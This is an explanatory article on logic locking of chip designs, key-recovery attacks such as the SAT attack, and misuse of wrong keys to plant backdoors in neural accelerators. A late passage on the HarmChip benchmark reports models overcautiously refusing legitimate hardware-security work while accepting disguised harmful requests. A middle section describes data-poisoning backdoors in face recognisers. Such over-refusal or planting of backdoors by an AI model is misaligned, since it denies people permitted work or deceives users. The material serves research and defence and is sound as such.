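# Logic locking of chip designs and its misuse to plant backdoors in neural-network accelerators

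## Locked chips, secret keys and neural accelerators

Logic locking is a way of protecting a chip design from the companies that help make the chip. The designer adds extra inputs, called key inputs, to the circuit's logic so that the chip works correctly only when those inputs receive a secret string of bits, the correct key. The factory receives the complete circuit design but not the key, so any extra chips it makes without permission give wrong answers and should be hard to sell. Older papers call the method "logic encryption". Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Logic Encryption* that this name is misleading because the early schemes did not encrypt the logic.

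A chip with a wrong key usually still runs, but it makes mistakes on certain inputs, and they are the same every time. In *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in simulation that a carefully chosen wrong key can turn those mistakes into a backdoor in a neural accelerator, a chip that runs neural networks.

### From source code to a sold chip

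Most companies that design chips own no factory, because a modern plant costs too much and requires too much process knowledge for a single design firm to build. They send their designs to outside factories called foundries. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes what they must then trust to happen. The files must reach the foundry unaltered, nobody may tamper with the masks and wafers on the way, and the foundry must build exactly what the files specify.

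A chip starts as source code in a hardware description language, which specifies what the chip stores and how the stored values change at each tick of its clock. Designers rarely write all of this code. They buy finished blocks from other firms and join them to their own. A synthesis program then translates the code into a netlist, a list of the circuit's gates and the wires between them. The design house normally adds the lock at this point. Other software places the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, a file (usually in GDSII format) that holds the geometric shapes of each layer of the chip. The foundry uses these shapes to make masks, the stencils for patterning silicon wafers. A test facility checks the chips for defects and packages them. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (Tan, Karri and colleagues, 2020) describes a flow in which the chips then return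 to the design house, which unlocks them by loading the correct key and sends them to market.

There is no standard list of these stages. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a 2025 white paper from the US standards agency NIST, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues count eight, from first concept to end of life. They call the loading of keys and other sensitive data "provisioning". The parties involved in these stages hold very different things.

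| Party | What it holds | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design house | Source code, original netlist, correct key | Hide a malicious circuit in the design; leak the key |
| Integrator of bought-in blocks | A block-by-block view of the locked design | Copy blocks; add a malicious circuit |
| Foundry | The full layout, and experience of many other firms' designs | Overproduce, copy or alter the chip |
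| Test facility | Locked chips, some test inputs and their expected outputs | Let altered or untested chips through |
| Whoever loads the key | Locked chips and the correct key | Leak the key; load a different one |
| Buyer | A working chip | Take it apart; use it to look up right answers |
| Dealer in discarded chips | Old working chips | Sell them as new |

*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek, 2026) distinguishes overproduction from piracy. A foundry overproduces by running extra wafers with masks it already has. It doesn't need to understand the design, but it needs a key that makes the extra chips work. A pirate wants the design itself, and can be the foundry, working back from the layout to the netlist, or a customer who strips a purchased chip layer by layer and photographs it. Counterfeiters may sell clones made from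 a stolen design, or pass off worn chips as new.

One person could be enough to tamper with a chip. Layouts consist largely of standard cells, which are ready-made drawings of single gates from the foundry's library. An employee with access to the layout files, or an outsider who intercepts them, could swap one cell for another from the same library, and the rest of the production line would build the altered chip by its normal procedures. Dorschel and colleagues therefore study only such swaps. If the whole foundry were malicious, it could change almost anything, and they see no practical defence against an attacker without limits.

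Tan and colleagues compare five protective techniques by whether each can stop piracy by an integrator, a foundry, a test facility and an end user. Split manufacturing, which divides the work between factories, covers only the foundry. Camouflaged gates, which look alike under a microscope, cover only the end user. Locking is the only technique listed as covering all four, but the list is based on what locking is meant to do, and much of the research since has consisted of breaking particular locks. Proponents of locking also hoped it would make tampering harder. An attacker who hides a malicious circuit wants it to be triggered by a signal that rarely changes, and the key gates alter how often signals change in a way the attacker cannot predict.

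Logic locking doesn't help if the design house or the party loading the keys is dishonest, since the design house has the original design and the other party has the key. Rekhi and colleagues say this explicitly about theft. For sabotage, they assume that malicious circuits can enter only during design, integration or manufacturing, and they leave out provisioning, when the keys are loaded. That is reasonable for added circuitry, but it misses sabotage through the key itself, which adds no circuitry and happens during provisioning.

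### What a key does to a circuit

Write $F(x)$ for the output that the designer intends for input $x$, and $F_L(x,k)$ for the output of the locked circuit when it holds key $k$. With $m$ key bits there are $2^m$ possible keys. The lock is sound if, for the correct key $k^*$,

$$F_L(x,k^*) = F(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

This condition doesn't restrict what the chip does under a wrong key. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (Karimian, 2026), a survey of hardware security, adds the requirement that a wrong key should corrupt the output for a large or security-critical share of inputs. But this is a design goal, and some well-known locks sacrifice it to make the key harder to recover.

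A small circuit shows what wrong keys do. A majority voter takes three one-bit inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. It can be built from three AND gates, for the pairs $ab$, $bc$ and $ca$, and an OR gate that combines their results. To lock the circuit, a designer can add key gates to two of the internal wires. The wire from $ab$ goes through an XOR gate with key bit $k_1$, which passes the signal unchanged when $k_1=0$ and flips it when $k_1=1$. The wire from $ca$ goes through an XNOR gate with key bit $k_2$, which passes the signal unchanged when $k_2=1$ and flips it when $k_2=0$. The correct key $k_1k_2$ is therefore 01.

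| Input $abc$ | Key 01 (correct) | Key 00 | Key 11 | Key 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The error rate of a key is the fraction of possible inputs on which the circuit gives a wrong output with that key:

$$e(k) = \frac{\left|\{x \in X : F_L(x,k) \neq F(x)\}\right|}{|X|},$$

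where $X$ is the set of all inputs. Karimian calls the same quantity "output corruptibility". In the toy circuit keys 00 and 11 each fail on five inputs of eight, an error rate of 62.5%. Key 10, which has both bits wrong, fails on only four. So a key that is further from the correct one, bit for bit, can do less damage. An average over all wrong keys can hide this sort of thing, and Karimian recommends reporting the minimum as well, because an attacker needs only one key that works well enough.

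The errors are deterministic because a key bit enters a gate like any other signal and stays fixed once loaded. A locked block with a wrong key is therefore an ordinary circuit that computes a different function. With key 00, the voter outputs 0 on input 101 and 1 on every other input. Every defect-free chip from the same layout will do this every time. Faults from heat, radiation or an unstable power supply are not this regular.

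The design house usually writes the correct key into tamper-proof memory on the finished chip, which keeps the key when the power is off. Karimian lists alternatives in which the chip loads the key during a secure start-up, or derives it each time from tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique. In every case the key must travel along wires into registers, the small memory cells inside the logic, and a strong lock is of little use if somebody can read the key on the way.

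### Attackers with and without a working chip

Researchers judge locks against two standard attackers. The first has only the locked netlist, which a foundry can reconstruct from the layout. The second also has an oracle, an unlocked chip that the attacker can query.

The table above shows the difference. Somebody with the netlist can work out all four key columns, since the netlist determines $F_L(x,k)$ for every input and every key, but can't read directly from it which column the designer intended. Querying an oracle on input 000 identifies the column, because the oracle returns 0 and only key 01 gives that output. A query on 111 would not help, because all four keys give the same output there. *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (Thornton, 2026) treats attacks of this kind as shrinking a set of candidate keys, where each answer eliminates the keys that disagree with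 it. How fast the set shrinks for a real lock, with perhaps 128 key bits, depends on the choice of queries.

Real locked blocks also sit deep inside a chip, where the outer pins do not reach them directly, so the attacker uses circuitry built for testing. A digital chip consists of blocks of gates with registers between them, and at each clock tick the registers capture what the gates have just computed. Designers add wiring that can join the registers end to end into a scan chain. The attacker switches the chip to test mode and shifts a chosen pattern into the registers, one bit per tick. The attacker then runs the chip for a single tick in normal mode, returns to test mode and shifts the captured results out. If three registers feed the majority voter, shifting in 101 and reading back 1 is one query of that block alone.

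An oracle is far more informative when the attacker can use its scan chain, and most oracle-based attacks assume this access. Xu and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker buys an unlocked chip on the open market and finds its scan chain enabled. This assumption is standard in the field and fairly generous to the attacker. Manufacturers commonly disable test access before shipping a chip, and a custom accelerator that a company builds for its own data centres may never be on sale. There is also no oracle until somebody has unlocked the first chips. Some attacks use only the ordinary inputs and outputs, and Karn and colleagues report that recent work has moved largely to attacks with no oracle at all.

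Tan and colleagues regard a foundry colluding with an end user as the plausible worst case. The foundry supplies the netlist and the user supplies the working chip. The user may be the foundry itself, if it buys back a chip it made.

### How an accelerator computes a neuron

A neural network is a set of simple numerical units, called neurons, in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function $f$:

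$$x_i^{(l)} = f\!\left(\sum_j w_{ij}^{(l)}\, x_j^{(l-1)} + b_i^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $x_j^{(l-1)}$ is the output of neuron $j$ in the previous layer, $w_{ij}^{(l)}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron $i$, and $b_i^{(l)}$ is the bias. The result is the neuron's activation. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 1, and the bias is −0.5. The weighted sum is 1.5, and adding the bias gives 1.0. The common function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves 1.0 unchanged. With a bias of −2, the total would be −0.5 and the activation 0. In a network that classifies images, the last layer produces one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score.

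Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding. The basic part of an accelerator is therefore the multiply-accumulate unit, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Three such steps give the weighted sum in the example. An accelerator has many of these units working at once. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on such chips and defences against them, notes that data generally moves between the units on a fixed schedule, without the "if this, then that" branches of ordinary programs. The weights are mostly stored in separate memory chips, because a large network has too many to fit on the accelerator.

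A common layout for the units is the systolic array, a grid in which each unit exchanges data only with its neighbours. In one version every unit holds a single weight. At each tick it takes an input from the left and a running total from above, adds its own product to the total, then sends the input on to the right and the new total down. The weighted sum for one neuron comes out at the bottom of each column.

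A network has far more neurons than a chip has columns, so each column computes several neurons in turn. A grid four columns wide computes a layer of twelve neurons in three passes, with new weights for each pass, and the first column handles neurons 1, 5 and 9. An error built into that column can therefore affect all three. Xu and colleagues distinguish the model's neurons from the "hardware neuron" that executes them, and they simulate locked hardware neurons that each execute either one model neuron or several.

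The gates process each of these numbers as a pattern of bits. If a designer locks a multiplier or the circuit for the nonlinear function, the input $x$ in the definition of the lock is a number passing through the network, and a wrong key corrupts certain values. The error rate is then a poor guide to harm, because it counts every possible input once, whereas a trained network sends some values through a given neuron constantly and others never. A key that corrupts one value in 10,000 may go unnoticed for the life of the chip, or it may cause a failure whenever the network receives a certain kind of picture.

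### Hardware trojans and neural trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit, made of a trigger that activates under a rare condition and a payload that does the harm. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on locating trojans in source code, adopts a classification with four kinds of payload: those that change what the circuit computes, leak information, stop the device from working or make it perform worse. For example, a hidden comparator might check for one particular 32-bit number on an internal bus and then grant administrator rights. A tester trying random numbers would have about one chance in 4.3 billion per attempt of setting it off. Lee and colleagues say ordinary factory tests fail for the same reason, since they are designed to find manufacturing defects and may never activate the trigger.

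A neural trojan also behaves normally until a trigger appears, but it is a backdoor in a neural network and needs no change to any circuit. The attacker usually plants it in the weights during training. The standard example, which Xu and colleagues repeat, is a face recogniser that works accurately until someone puts on a specific pair of sunglasses. The network then identifies anyone wearing them as one particular person, because one neuron or a small group of neurons responds so strongly to the glasses that it outweighs everything else in the picture.

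Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, built such recognisers. Their attacker knew neither the model nor its training data and could only add a few pictures to a training set of roughly 600,000. The added pictures showed faces with a pair of glasses pasted on digitally, all labelled as the person to be impersonated. With 57 of these, new faces wearing the same pasted glasses passed as that person about 90% of the time, while other glasses never worked. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, against 97.83% for a clean model, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

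Real glasses were less reliable. Five people were photographed from five angles in sunglasses and in reading glasses. This time, for each person tested, the training set also included real photographs of the other four. With the sunglasses, two of the five people got through every time after only 40 poisoned pictures, but the other three still failed on some photographs after 200. The reading glasses did worse.

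A hardware trojan stays in the chip whichever network the chip runs, and in principle a microscope can reveal it. A neural trojan is in the network's weights, so it is copied with them onto any hardware, and the network's owner might remove it by retraining the network. A trojan key, the wrong key that Xu and colleagues look for, changes only the bits in the key memory and leaves the chip's layout and the network's weights unchanged.

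## The first key-gate locks and the attack that recovers their keys

Roy, Koushanfar and Markov introduced locks made of XOR and XNOR gates in *EPIC* (2008), short for "ending piracy of integrated circuits". The key gates are part of the layout, so every copy of the chip has the same correct key. A factory that received this key unencrypted could unlock as many chips as it liked. Under EPIC, each chip therefore generates its own identity from small manufacturing differences, and the design's owner sends the key encrypted for that one chip. The chip decrypts the key internally and has no input for entering it directly.

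Roy and colleagues expected this to have almost no effect on speed or power, and to leave the normal procedures for verifying and testing chips unchanged. In Machine Design's *Unique Locks on Microchips Could Reduce Hardware Piracy*, Markov conceded that somebody with a hundred million dollars could take a chip apart and copy it. He said the aim was to make a licence cheaper than forgery. By that standard, a lock should be judged by how much it costs to find the key.

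The claim about testing was too optimistic. Plaza and Markov (2014), in *Protecting Integrated Circuits from Piracy with Test-aware Logic Locking*, point out that a locked chip fails the factory's tests, so somebody has to unlock it first, most likely at the foundry. The foundry, which the designer distrusts, then has both unlocked chips and the expected test results. Plaza and Markov recommend unlocking the chips somewhere else. To make that possible, they propose a different lock that uses multiplexers (gates that pass on one of two inputs) and lets the chip give the expected test responses whatever key it holds.

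### Four keys for a small circuit

A designer can lock the circuit $y = (a \text{ AND } b) \text{ OR } c$ by putting an XOR key gate with key bit $k_1$ after the AND gate and an XNOR key gate with key bit $k_2$ at the output. As in the majority voter, the XOR gate needs a 0 and the XNOR gate needs a 1, so the correct key $k_1k_2$ is 01.

| Input $abc$ | Key 01 (correct) | Key 11 | Key 10 | Key 00 |
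|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs | none | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Key 00 has the highest possible error rate, but it hardly protects the design, because a pirate could repair the chip by inverting its output. Keys 11 and 10 both have an error rate of 50%. Key 11 fails whenever $c$ is 0 and key 10 fails whenever $c$ is 1, so someone who never used an input with $c=1$ would not notice that key 10 was wrong.

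An attacker with an oracle can find this key using ordinary test software. The timeline of attacks in Guin and Subramanyan's tutorial *Logic Locking* (2019) starts with one that Rajendran and colleagues published in 2012. Chip testers already had programs that search for inputs on which a wire stuck at 0 or 1 would change the output. A key bit is similarly a wire with a fixed value, but the attacker doesn't know that value. On input 001 the OR gate outputs 1 whatever $k_1$ is, so the chip's output equals $k_2$. The oracle returns 1, so $k_2$ is 1, and input 000 then reveals $k_1$. As a defense, Rajendran and colleagues proposed placing the key gates so that they interfere with each other and no single input exposes either bit.

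Plaza and Markov found a cruder method that usually works. It starts from a random key and flips one bit at a time, undoing any flip that makes more of the test responses wrong. If it gets stuck, it starts again from another random key. On the small circuit, going from key 00 to 01 cuts the number of wrong outputs from eight to zero. Going from 00 to 10 also cuts the errors, to four, even though both bits are now wrong. The method succeeds on larger circuits despite such misleading improvements, which Plaza and Markov took as a hint of some underlying mathematical structure. They add that a pirate who knows the key still has to get it into the chip. With EPIC that means making a small change to the masks, which requires expertise and equipment that a dishonest foundry has.

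### How the SAT attack works

A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a logical formula and either finds values for its variables that make it true or proves that none exist. No known method is fast on every formula, but Guin and Subramanyan note that modern solvers regularly handle practical ones with millions of variables. A circuit is easy to translate into a formula by giving each gate a variable for its output and a few clauses that force this variable to match the gate's logic. For the AND gate $d = a \text{ AND } b$, the clauses are $(\neg a \vee \neg b \vee d)$, $(a \vee \neg d)$ and $(b \vee \neg d)$.

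*Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015) presents an attack that uses such a solver to choose its queries to the oracle.

1. The attacker writes the locked circuit into a formula twice. The two copies share the input $x$ but have separate keys, $k_A$ and $k_B$, and the formula requires their outputs to differ.
2. The solver looks for values that satisfy the formula. If it finds some, $x$ is a distinguishing input, meaning that at least two candidate keys disagree on it.
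3. The attacker applies $x$ to the oracle and records the correct output.
4. The attacker adds a constraint to the formula: on this input, both keys must give the output that the oracle gave.
5. The attacker returns to step 2 and repeats until the solver proves that no distinguishing input remains. Any key that satisfies all the constraints is then a working key.

After $t$ queries with inputs $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and oracle outputs $y_1,\dots,y_t$, the solver is therefore looking for $x$, $k_A$ and $k_B$ such that

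$$F_L(x,k_A) \neq F_L(x,k_B) \quad\text{and}\quad F_L(x_i,k_A)=F_L(x_i,k_B)=y_i \ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,t.$$

On the small circuit, all four keys are candidates at the start. Suppose the solver returns input 000, on which keys 01 and 11 disagree. The oracle outputs 0. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ all 0, the locked circuit reduces to $k_1 \text{ XNOR } k_2$, so the two key bits must differ, which eliminates 00 and 11. The remaining keys, 01 and 10, agree on every input with $c=0$, so the solver has to choose an input with $c=1$, such as 001. On that input the locked circuit reduces to $k_2$, and the oracle outputs 1, so $k_2=1$ and $k_1=0$. Only one key is left, so the attack ends after two of the eight possible queries.

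An attacker who picked inputs at random might have tried 000, 010, 100 and 110. After those four queries, keys 01 and 10 would both still fit, and the answers would not show that more queries were needed. The proof in step 5 removes this uncertainty. The correct key always agrees with the oracle, so no constraint can eliminate it. Once no input separates any two surviving keys, they must all compute the same function as the correct key, even on inputs the attacker never tried.

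The attack can leave more than one working key. Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, give the example of two XOR key gates in a row on the same wire. When both key bits are 1, each gate inverts the signal and the two inversions cancel, so 11 works as well as 00.

### How well it worked

Subramanyan and colleagues attacked 441 circuits locked with six published methods, including multipliers and hardware for the DES cipher. They recovered the keys of 418 (95%), each within ten hours, and all six methods proved vulnerable. When the attack failed, a second algorithm could still reveal some of the key bits. Subramanyan adds in a blog post, *HOST 2015 Paper and Code Online*, that the attack defeated the 2012 remedy of interfering key gates, and that it often worked even when the lock added 50% to the chip's area.

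El Massad and colleagues used much the same technique on camouflaged gates in *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (2015), and claim in the subtitle to get results "within minutes". According to *Reverse Engineering Camouflaged Sequential Circuits Without Scan Access* (2017), the attack broke every camouflaging scheme that existed at the time.

Adding key bits does little to stop the attack. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, but Zhong and Guin found that the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the key length, and sometimes falls when the designer adds more key gates. Each answer from the oracle establishes relations between key bits, such as "these two bits differ" in the example, and eliminates every key that violates them. With 100 undecided bits, that one relation eliminates half of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible keys.

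Thornton measures the attacker's progress in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys still possible. The small lock starts at 2 bits, drops to 1 after the first query and reaches 0 after the second. Thornton calculated the number of bits remaining exactly for 70 locked circuits from TrustHub, a public collection of hardware-security benchmarks. In every case, the oracle's answers left fewer bits than the advertised key length. This is a weak result, because a single useful answer is enough to produce it, but an exact count is still a better measure of a lock than its key length.

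The number of queries only partly determines how long the attack takes. On a multiplier circuit called c6288, Zhong and Guin found that the solver spent most of its time on the last step, proving that no distinguishing input remained. The hardest circuit to attack in the 2015 experiments was c2670, a small circuit that happens to contain a wide tree of AND gates. Such a tree outputs 1 for only one combination of its inputs, so most queries reveal little about the key. For a tree with $N$ locked inputs, Guin and Subramanyan put the average number of queries at about $2^N/2$, half the number of possible keys. Designers later added similar structures on purpose to make point-function locks.

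Other designers tried to make each query harder to compute. One way is to replace gates with look-up tables, small memories whose contents come from the key. In *Late Breaking Results*, Hu, Cherupalli and colleagues (2024) at the chip-design software company Synopsys tested eight circuits with such a lock, each with 156 key bits. The original SAT attack needed between half an hour and 44 hours per circuit. They then dropped the assumption that the attacker needs the correct key. They divided the possible inputs into 16 groups, looked for a key that worked within each group, and ran the 16 searches in parallel. The circuit that had taken 44 hours now took under ten minutes. The method was slower than the original on one circuit, but on six of the eight it would have been faster even on a single processor core.

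In the four-key example, this works because key 10 is right whenever $c=0$ and key 11 is right whenever $c=1$. A pirate could store both keys, add a multiplexer that selects between them according to $c$, and have a circuit that works correctly on every input without learning the correct key. The multiplexer changes the design, so this method suits someone making a clone better than a foundry running extra wafers from existing masks. The example also shows that a wrong key can work correctly on every input in a chosen subset, which is much the same property a trojan key needs.

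### Reading the key from the netlist

All these attacks need a source of correct outputs, usually an unlocked chip with an open scan chain. Without one, an attacker can still examine how the key gates fit into the circuit. If the designer leaves the gates as first drawn, an XOR gate means a key bit of 0 and an XNOR gate means 1, so a diagram of the small circuit reveals the key. Guin and Subramanyan show the same flaw in a lock made of AND and OR gates, where an AND gate passes its signal only when the key bit is 1 and an OR gate only when it is 0.

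The usual precaution is to move inverters around. An XNOR gate is equivalent to an inverter followed by an XOR gate, and in the small circuit the inverter can merge with the OR gate to make a NOR gate:

$$y = \text{NOT}\big(((a \text{ AND } b) \text{ XOR } k_1) \text{ OR } c\big) \text{ XOR } k_2.$$

Both key gates are now XOR gates, yet the correct key is still 01. Synthesis software makes such changes automatically, but Karn and colleagues explain that it makes them predictably and close to the key gate. An attacker can therefore lock other circuits with known keys, run them through the same software, and train a machine-learning model to infer a key bit from the gates around it. OMLA is one such attack. The SCOPE tool needs no training. It sets a key bit to 0 and then to 1, synthesises the circuit each time and compares the results. A wrong value may make some of the logic redundant, in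 which case the software deletes that logic and the circuit is smaller.

Designers responded with locks that avoid this link between gate type and key bit. In one kind, each key bit controls a multiplexer that chooses between the true wire and a decoy. The designer connects the two in random order so that the multiplexer alone doesn't reveal the key bit. The surrounding circuit can still reveal it, because real circuits have regular patterns of connection that the decoy often doesn't fit. MuxLink, a program that uses these patterns to predict the true wire, reached accuracies of up to 100% on locks of this type.

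In *INSIGHT*, Mankali, Sinanoglu and Patnaik (2024) report the most direct test of locks in commercial use. Their attack uses a graph neural network, which takes a circuit's gates and connections as input, and it can show which features of the circuit led to a prediction. They tested it on seven locks that earlier machine-learning attacks had failed to break, including two that the chip industry had adopted. The circuits included several complete processors, such as Google's Ibex, and in one case study they recovered keys from locks made with TestMAX, a widely used commercial tool from Synopsys. On average, the attack predicted key bits 2.87, 1.75 and 1.67 times as accurately as three sets of earlier attacks.

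These ratios are less informative than they look. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so an attack that INSIGHT beat by a factor of 2.87 averaged at most about 35%, while random guessing would get about half the bits right. The usefulness of a partly correct key also depends on the attacker's goal. A foundry that wants to sell working chips and has 90% of a 128-bit key right, but doesn't know which 13 or so bits are wrong, still has about $10^{17}$ combinations to consider. It would need more information to correct the key, which a few oracle queries might supply. A pirate who only wants to understand the design may not need the key at all. Karn and colleagues point to a separate program, GNN-RE, that can identify functional parts of a circuit, such as adders, even with the lock in place.

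By late 2025 researchers had also broken combinations of locks by separating them and attacking each one. Karn and colleagues concluded that adding key gates to a finished netlist is the wrong approach, and proposed scrambling the netlist itself. Their software rewrites a circuit using only NAND and NOR gates, records these as a string of 0s and 1s, encrypts the string with AES, and turns the result back into gates. The new circuit computes a completely different function, so a second circuit corrects its outputs, and key bits control how the two connect.

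They report that this withstands attacks without an oracle better than earlier locks do, while using less chip area and power. They did not test it against an attacker with an oracle, and it looks weak against one. In their design, a wrong key bit only inverts one output. An attacker could load any key into a simulation, compare its outputs with the oracle's on a single input, and flip one key bit for each output that differs.

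### Locks designed by language models

Researchers now use large language models to design locks and to rebuild published ones. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) reviews several such tools. GLLaMoR gives a model the netlist as a list of connections and asks it to find the points where a key gate would matter most. In Hector, agents work in a loop. They design a lock, check that the correct key still gives the intended function, run a SAT attack, and use the results to improve the design.

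*LockForge* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a more basic problem, the lack of public code for most papers on locking. In its system, one model reads a paper, writes a program that applies the lock, and makes a checklist of what the lock should contain. Two other models, which see only the program, score it against the checklist and answer true-or-false questions about it. The system also runs the program on standard circuits. When GPT-5 wrote the code, all ten locks tested passed this last check with at most minor flaws. Two passed when DeepSeek-V3 wrote it, and none when Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

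The checklist could be a weak point, since the model that writes the code also writes the list that the other models use to judge it. But the checklist clearly helps, because without it GPT-5's programs scored between 2 and 6 out of 10, below the pass mark of 8. Saha and colleagues left attacks on the rebuilt locks for later work, so a pass means that the code matches the paper, not that the lock is secure.

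In *Can Agents Secure Hardware?*, Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues (2026) used agents to lock circuits, then ran the SAT attack on them. The agents chose where to put the key gates and which of five styles of lock to use, and conventional software built the circuit. The researchers tested three models on eight standard circuits with keys of 8, 16 and 32 bits, for a total of 72 runs. Every locked circuit worked with its correct key, and wrong keys corrupted between about 1% and 23% of outputs, depending mainly on the circuit. The SAT attack recovered the key every time, using only eight to ten queries on average, although a 32-bit key has more than four billion possible values.

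GPT-5 did little better here than Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from 2024. Wrong keys caused about 5% errors with either model's locks, and the SAT attack needed an average of 9.6 queries against GPT-5's locks and 8.0 against Llama's. The results were probably similar because all the models had to choose from the same fixed styles of lock, none of which resists the attack. A model free to invent its own lock might do better, and newer models are available, so the experiment is poor evidence about what agents can achieve.

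Language models can also help attackers. Knechtel and colleagues describe HarmChip, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests about hardware. The models often refused legitimate security work because it mentioned trojans, but almost never refused disguised harmful requests, such as an attack on a lock presented as routine optimisation. Stricter refusals would do little to protect the early locks, because Subramanyan and colleagues put their attack program online in 2015.

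## Locks whose wrong keys fail on very few inputs

Designers can slow the SAT attack by building hard-to-solve circuitry, such as AES encryption, into the lock, but *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2021) points out that this usually takes far too much chip area. Designers can instead make each answer from the oracle eliminate fewer keys, by using a lock whose wrong keys give the correct output for almost every input. Researchers call these designs point-function locks, after the point function, a circuit that outputs 1 for a single input pattern and 0 for all others.

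### SARLock and Anti-SAT

Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues published *SARLock*, one of the first such locks, in 2016. It compares the input with the loaded key and flips the output if they match. A second comparator, with the correct key wired into it, cancels the flip if the loaded key is the correct one. In symbols,

$$F_L(x,k) = F(x) \oplus [\,x = k \text{ and } k \neq k^*\,],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. With three input bits, three key bits and the correct key 101, the wrong outputs (marked ×) form a diagonal with one gap.

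| Input | Key 000 | Key 001 | Key 010 | Key 011 | Key 100 | Key 101 (correct) | Key 110 | Key 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | × | | | | | | | |
| 001 | | × | | | | | | |
| 010 | | | × | | | | | |
| 011 | | | | × | | | | |
| 100 | | | | | × | | | |
| 101 | | | | | | | | |
| 110 | | | | | | | × | |
| 111 | | | | | | | | × |

Each wrong key fails on one input of eight, an error rate of 12.5%. Querying the oracle on 010 eliminates only key 010. A query on 101 would eliminate nothing, so the solver never selects it. The attack needs seven queries to eliminate the seven wrong keys, which is no better than trying them one by one.

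With 64 bits there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ wrong keys, and an attacker who made a billion queries a second would need 585 years to rule them all out. But each wrong key gives a wrong output on only one input in $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. A dishonest foundry could therefore sell a chip with a wrong key, because a chip processing a billion random inputs a second would run for about 585 years, on average, before its first mistake.

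Anti-SAT, which Xie and Srivastava (2016) introduced in *Mitigating SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, has no correct key wired into it. The key has two halves, $k_1$ and $k_2$, each as long as the input. The lock XORs the input with each half and feeds the results to a function $g$, which outputs 1 only when all its bits are 1, and to the opposite function $\bar g$:

$$Y = g(x \oplus k_1) \wedge \bar g(x \oplus k_2).$$

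When $Y$ is 1, the lock flips a wire in the original circuit. If the key's two halves are equal, $g$ and $\bar g$ receive the same bits and can't both output 1, so $Y$ is always 0 and the chip works. (A designer can replace some XOR gates with XNOR gates, so that the halves must differ in a secret pattern instead.) If the halves don't match, $Y$ is 1 only on the input that makes $x \oplus k_1$ all ones. For example, with $k_1 = 010$ and any other $k_2$, the chip fails only on 101.

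For three input bits, this gives 64 keys, of which eight are correct. Each query eliminates the seven wrong keys that share one value of $k_1$, so the attack needs eight queries. A 128-bit Anti-SAT key therefore resists the SAT attack about as well as a 64-bit SARLock key.

Both locks attach to the original circuit and leave it complete. In a removal attack, an attacker finds the wire joining the lock to the circuit, cuts it and ties the loose end to a constant 0. The wire is easy to recognise in Anti-SAT because it almost never carries a 1. Xie and Srivastava acknowledged the problem in *Anti-SAT* (2017), a revised version of their paper, and proposed disguising the lock's circuitry. They proved that the disguise doesn't weaken the lock against the SAT attack.

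### Stripped-functionality locking

*Provably-Secure Logic Locking* (Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a more thorough defense against removal. In stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL), the designer first changes the circuit so that it gives a wrong output on a chosen input, the protected pattern. A restore unit then compares each input with the key and flips the output when they match. If the key equals the protected pattern, the flip corrects the wrong output. An attacker who removes the restore unit gets a circuit that is still wrong on the protected pattern.

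A wrong key fails on two inputs. If the protected pattern is 101 and the key is 010, the chip fails on 101, which nothing has repaired, and on 010, which the restore unit has flipped for no reason. Two variants protect more patterns:

- In SFLL-flex the key is a list of patterns. A wrong key fails on every protected pattern missing from its list and on every listed pattern that isn't protected.
- In SFLL-HD the protected patterns are all those that differ from the correct key in a fixed number of bits, the Hamming distance. A wrong key fails on inputs that lie at this distance from one of the two keys but not from the other.

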